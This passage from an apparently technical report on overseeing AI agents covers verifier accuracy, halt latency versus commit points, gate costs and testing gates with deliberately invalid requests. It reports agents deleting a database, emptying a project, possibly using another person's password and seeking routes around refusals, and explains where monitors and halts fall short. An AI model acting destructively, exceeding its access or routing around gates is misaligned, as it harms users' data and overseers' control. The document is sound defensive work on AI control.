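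VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the official checker had marked as failed. By the researchers' count, the checker had marked about 18 of them wrongly.

VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of Android tasks when it could only see the screen and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted three tasks in each case. The verifier for the staging task should therefore have its own read-only login to the hosting company's records.

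In the tests, the agent and the verifier used the same model, so they could misread an instruction in the same way. VeriCUA checks only whether the requested result exists, not how the agent produced it or what else the agent changed. It could accept a run in which the agent used somebody else's password, so the gate also needs the access log and the comparison of start and end states described earlier.

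### Why the check must come first

An overseer can stop a harmful action only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{commit}}$$

where $t_{\text{commit}}$ is the time from the start of the action to its commit point. The reported times differ enormously:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang's code checks a transition (median) | 0.08 milliseconds |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database | 9 seconds |
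| OpenAI's central system stops a job's model output after an order | Up to 35 seconds |
| VeriCUA checks one Android task | About 100 seconds |
| OpenAI's staff may investigate an alert before the process must stop | 30 minutes |

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* gives the nine-second figure, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the 35-second figure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports the 30-minute limit, after which OpenAI halts the process unless staff have confirmed a false alarm.

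These are different systems, so the comparison is only an illustration. If somebody had ordered a halt when the PocketOS deletion began, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the database would already have been gone for 26 seconds when the halt took effect. A faster halt might not have helped either, because stopping a model does not cancel a request it has already sent. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about withdrawing a login.

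Halting is more useful when harm builds up gradually. The clean-up script that emptied a developer's project took 103 seconds. If it deleted files at a steady rate, stopping it after 35 seconds would have saved about two thirds of them. The harness would have had to stop the script rather than the model, because the model had already finished writing it.

### What gates cost

A code check adds almost no delay, but getting its inputs can take longer, and Zhu and Wang's timings exclude the network and the model. VeriCUA's 100 seconds are trivial in a task that includes a week's wait, but they would be a burden for coding agents that change phase about seven times per run. A company should therefore put gates only where access widens or a commit point lies ahead. Continuous monitoring uses more computing power. OpenAI expects its own monitoring to add 20% to the computing power used by the work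 it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Research on approval fatigue suggests that rubber-stamping is a risk wherever a person has to approve something. A gate can reduce the administrator's work by checking facts in code, such as whether identifiers match, so that the administrator only has to decide whether the company still wants the data. But a page of passed checks may look like a recommendation to approve.

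A gate can also enforce the wrong rule. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark covers just one formal language, but a company shouldn't let a model write a gate's conditions without review. The administrator can check these conditions by saying which of a few examples the gate should refuse.

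The chance of a wrong refusal grows with the number of gates in a task. If each of six gates wrongly refuses 5% of valid requests, and the errors are independent, about 26% of tasks will have at least one wrong refusal. The agent may then look for another route, so the refusal should include the condition that failed and the person who can resolve it.

### Testing a gate with false requests

If a gate has never refused a request, its owner can't tell whether every request was valid or the gate lets everything through. The owner can find out by deliberately sending invalid requests. Each should differ from a valid request in one detail, so that a wrong answer points to a particular fault. The tests should also include some valid requests, because without them a gate that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

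| Test request | Correct response |
|---|---|
| It names the production database | Refuse |
| It includes the administrator's approval for a different task | Refuse |
| The agent says the backup works, but no restore record exists | Refuse |
| The connection log is unavailable | Stay closed and report the missing evidence |
| A program connects after the approval but before the command | Withdraw the login |
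| The agent sends the same request twice | Return the first result and delete nothing more |
| Every condition holds | Allow |

Zhu and Wang ran 65 such checks, 51 with something wrong and 14 without, and their system passed them all. They also altered its log in 2,692 ways, and for 1,631 of these they recalculated the log's checksums so that the false record looked intact. A separately written program rejected every altered version.

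Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a gate refuses all $n$ false requests, and those requests are a random sample of the ones it will face, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 51 requests this is about 6%. The requests are not a random sample, however, because people can write tests only for the faults they think of. A wide variety of tests is therefore more useful than many copies of the same one.

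Testers should run the tests against a dummy database and inspect it afterwards instead of trusting a "refused" message. They should also try forbidden operations with each login the gate issues. To test the approvers, the harness can occasionally show them a preview with the wrong identifier, as long as it blocks the operation whatever they answer.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the gate, the permissions or a tool, and add new tests based on experience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures. If the staging agent gets past a gate, the request that worked should become a permanent test.
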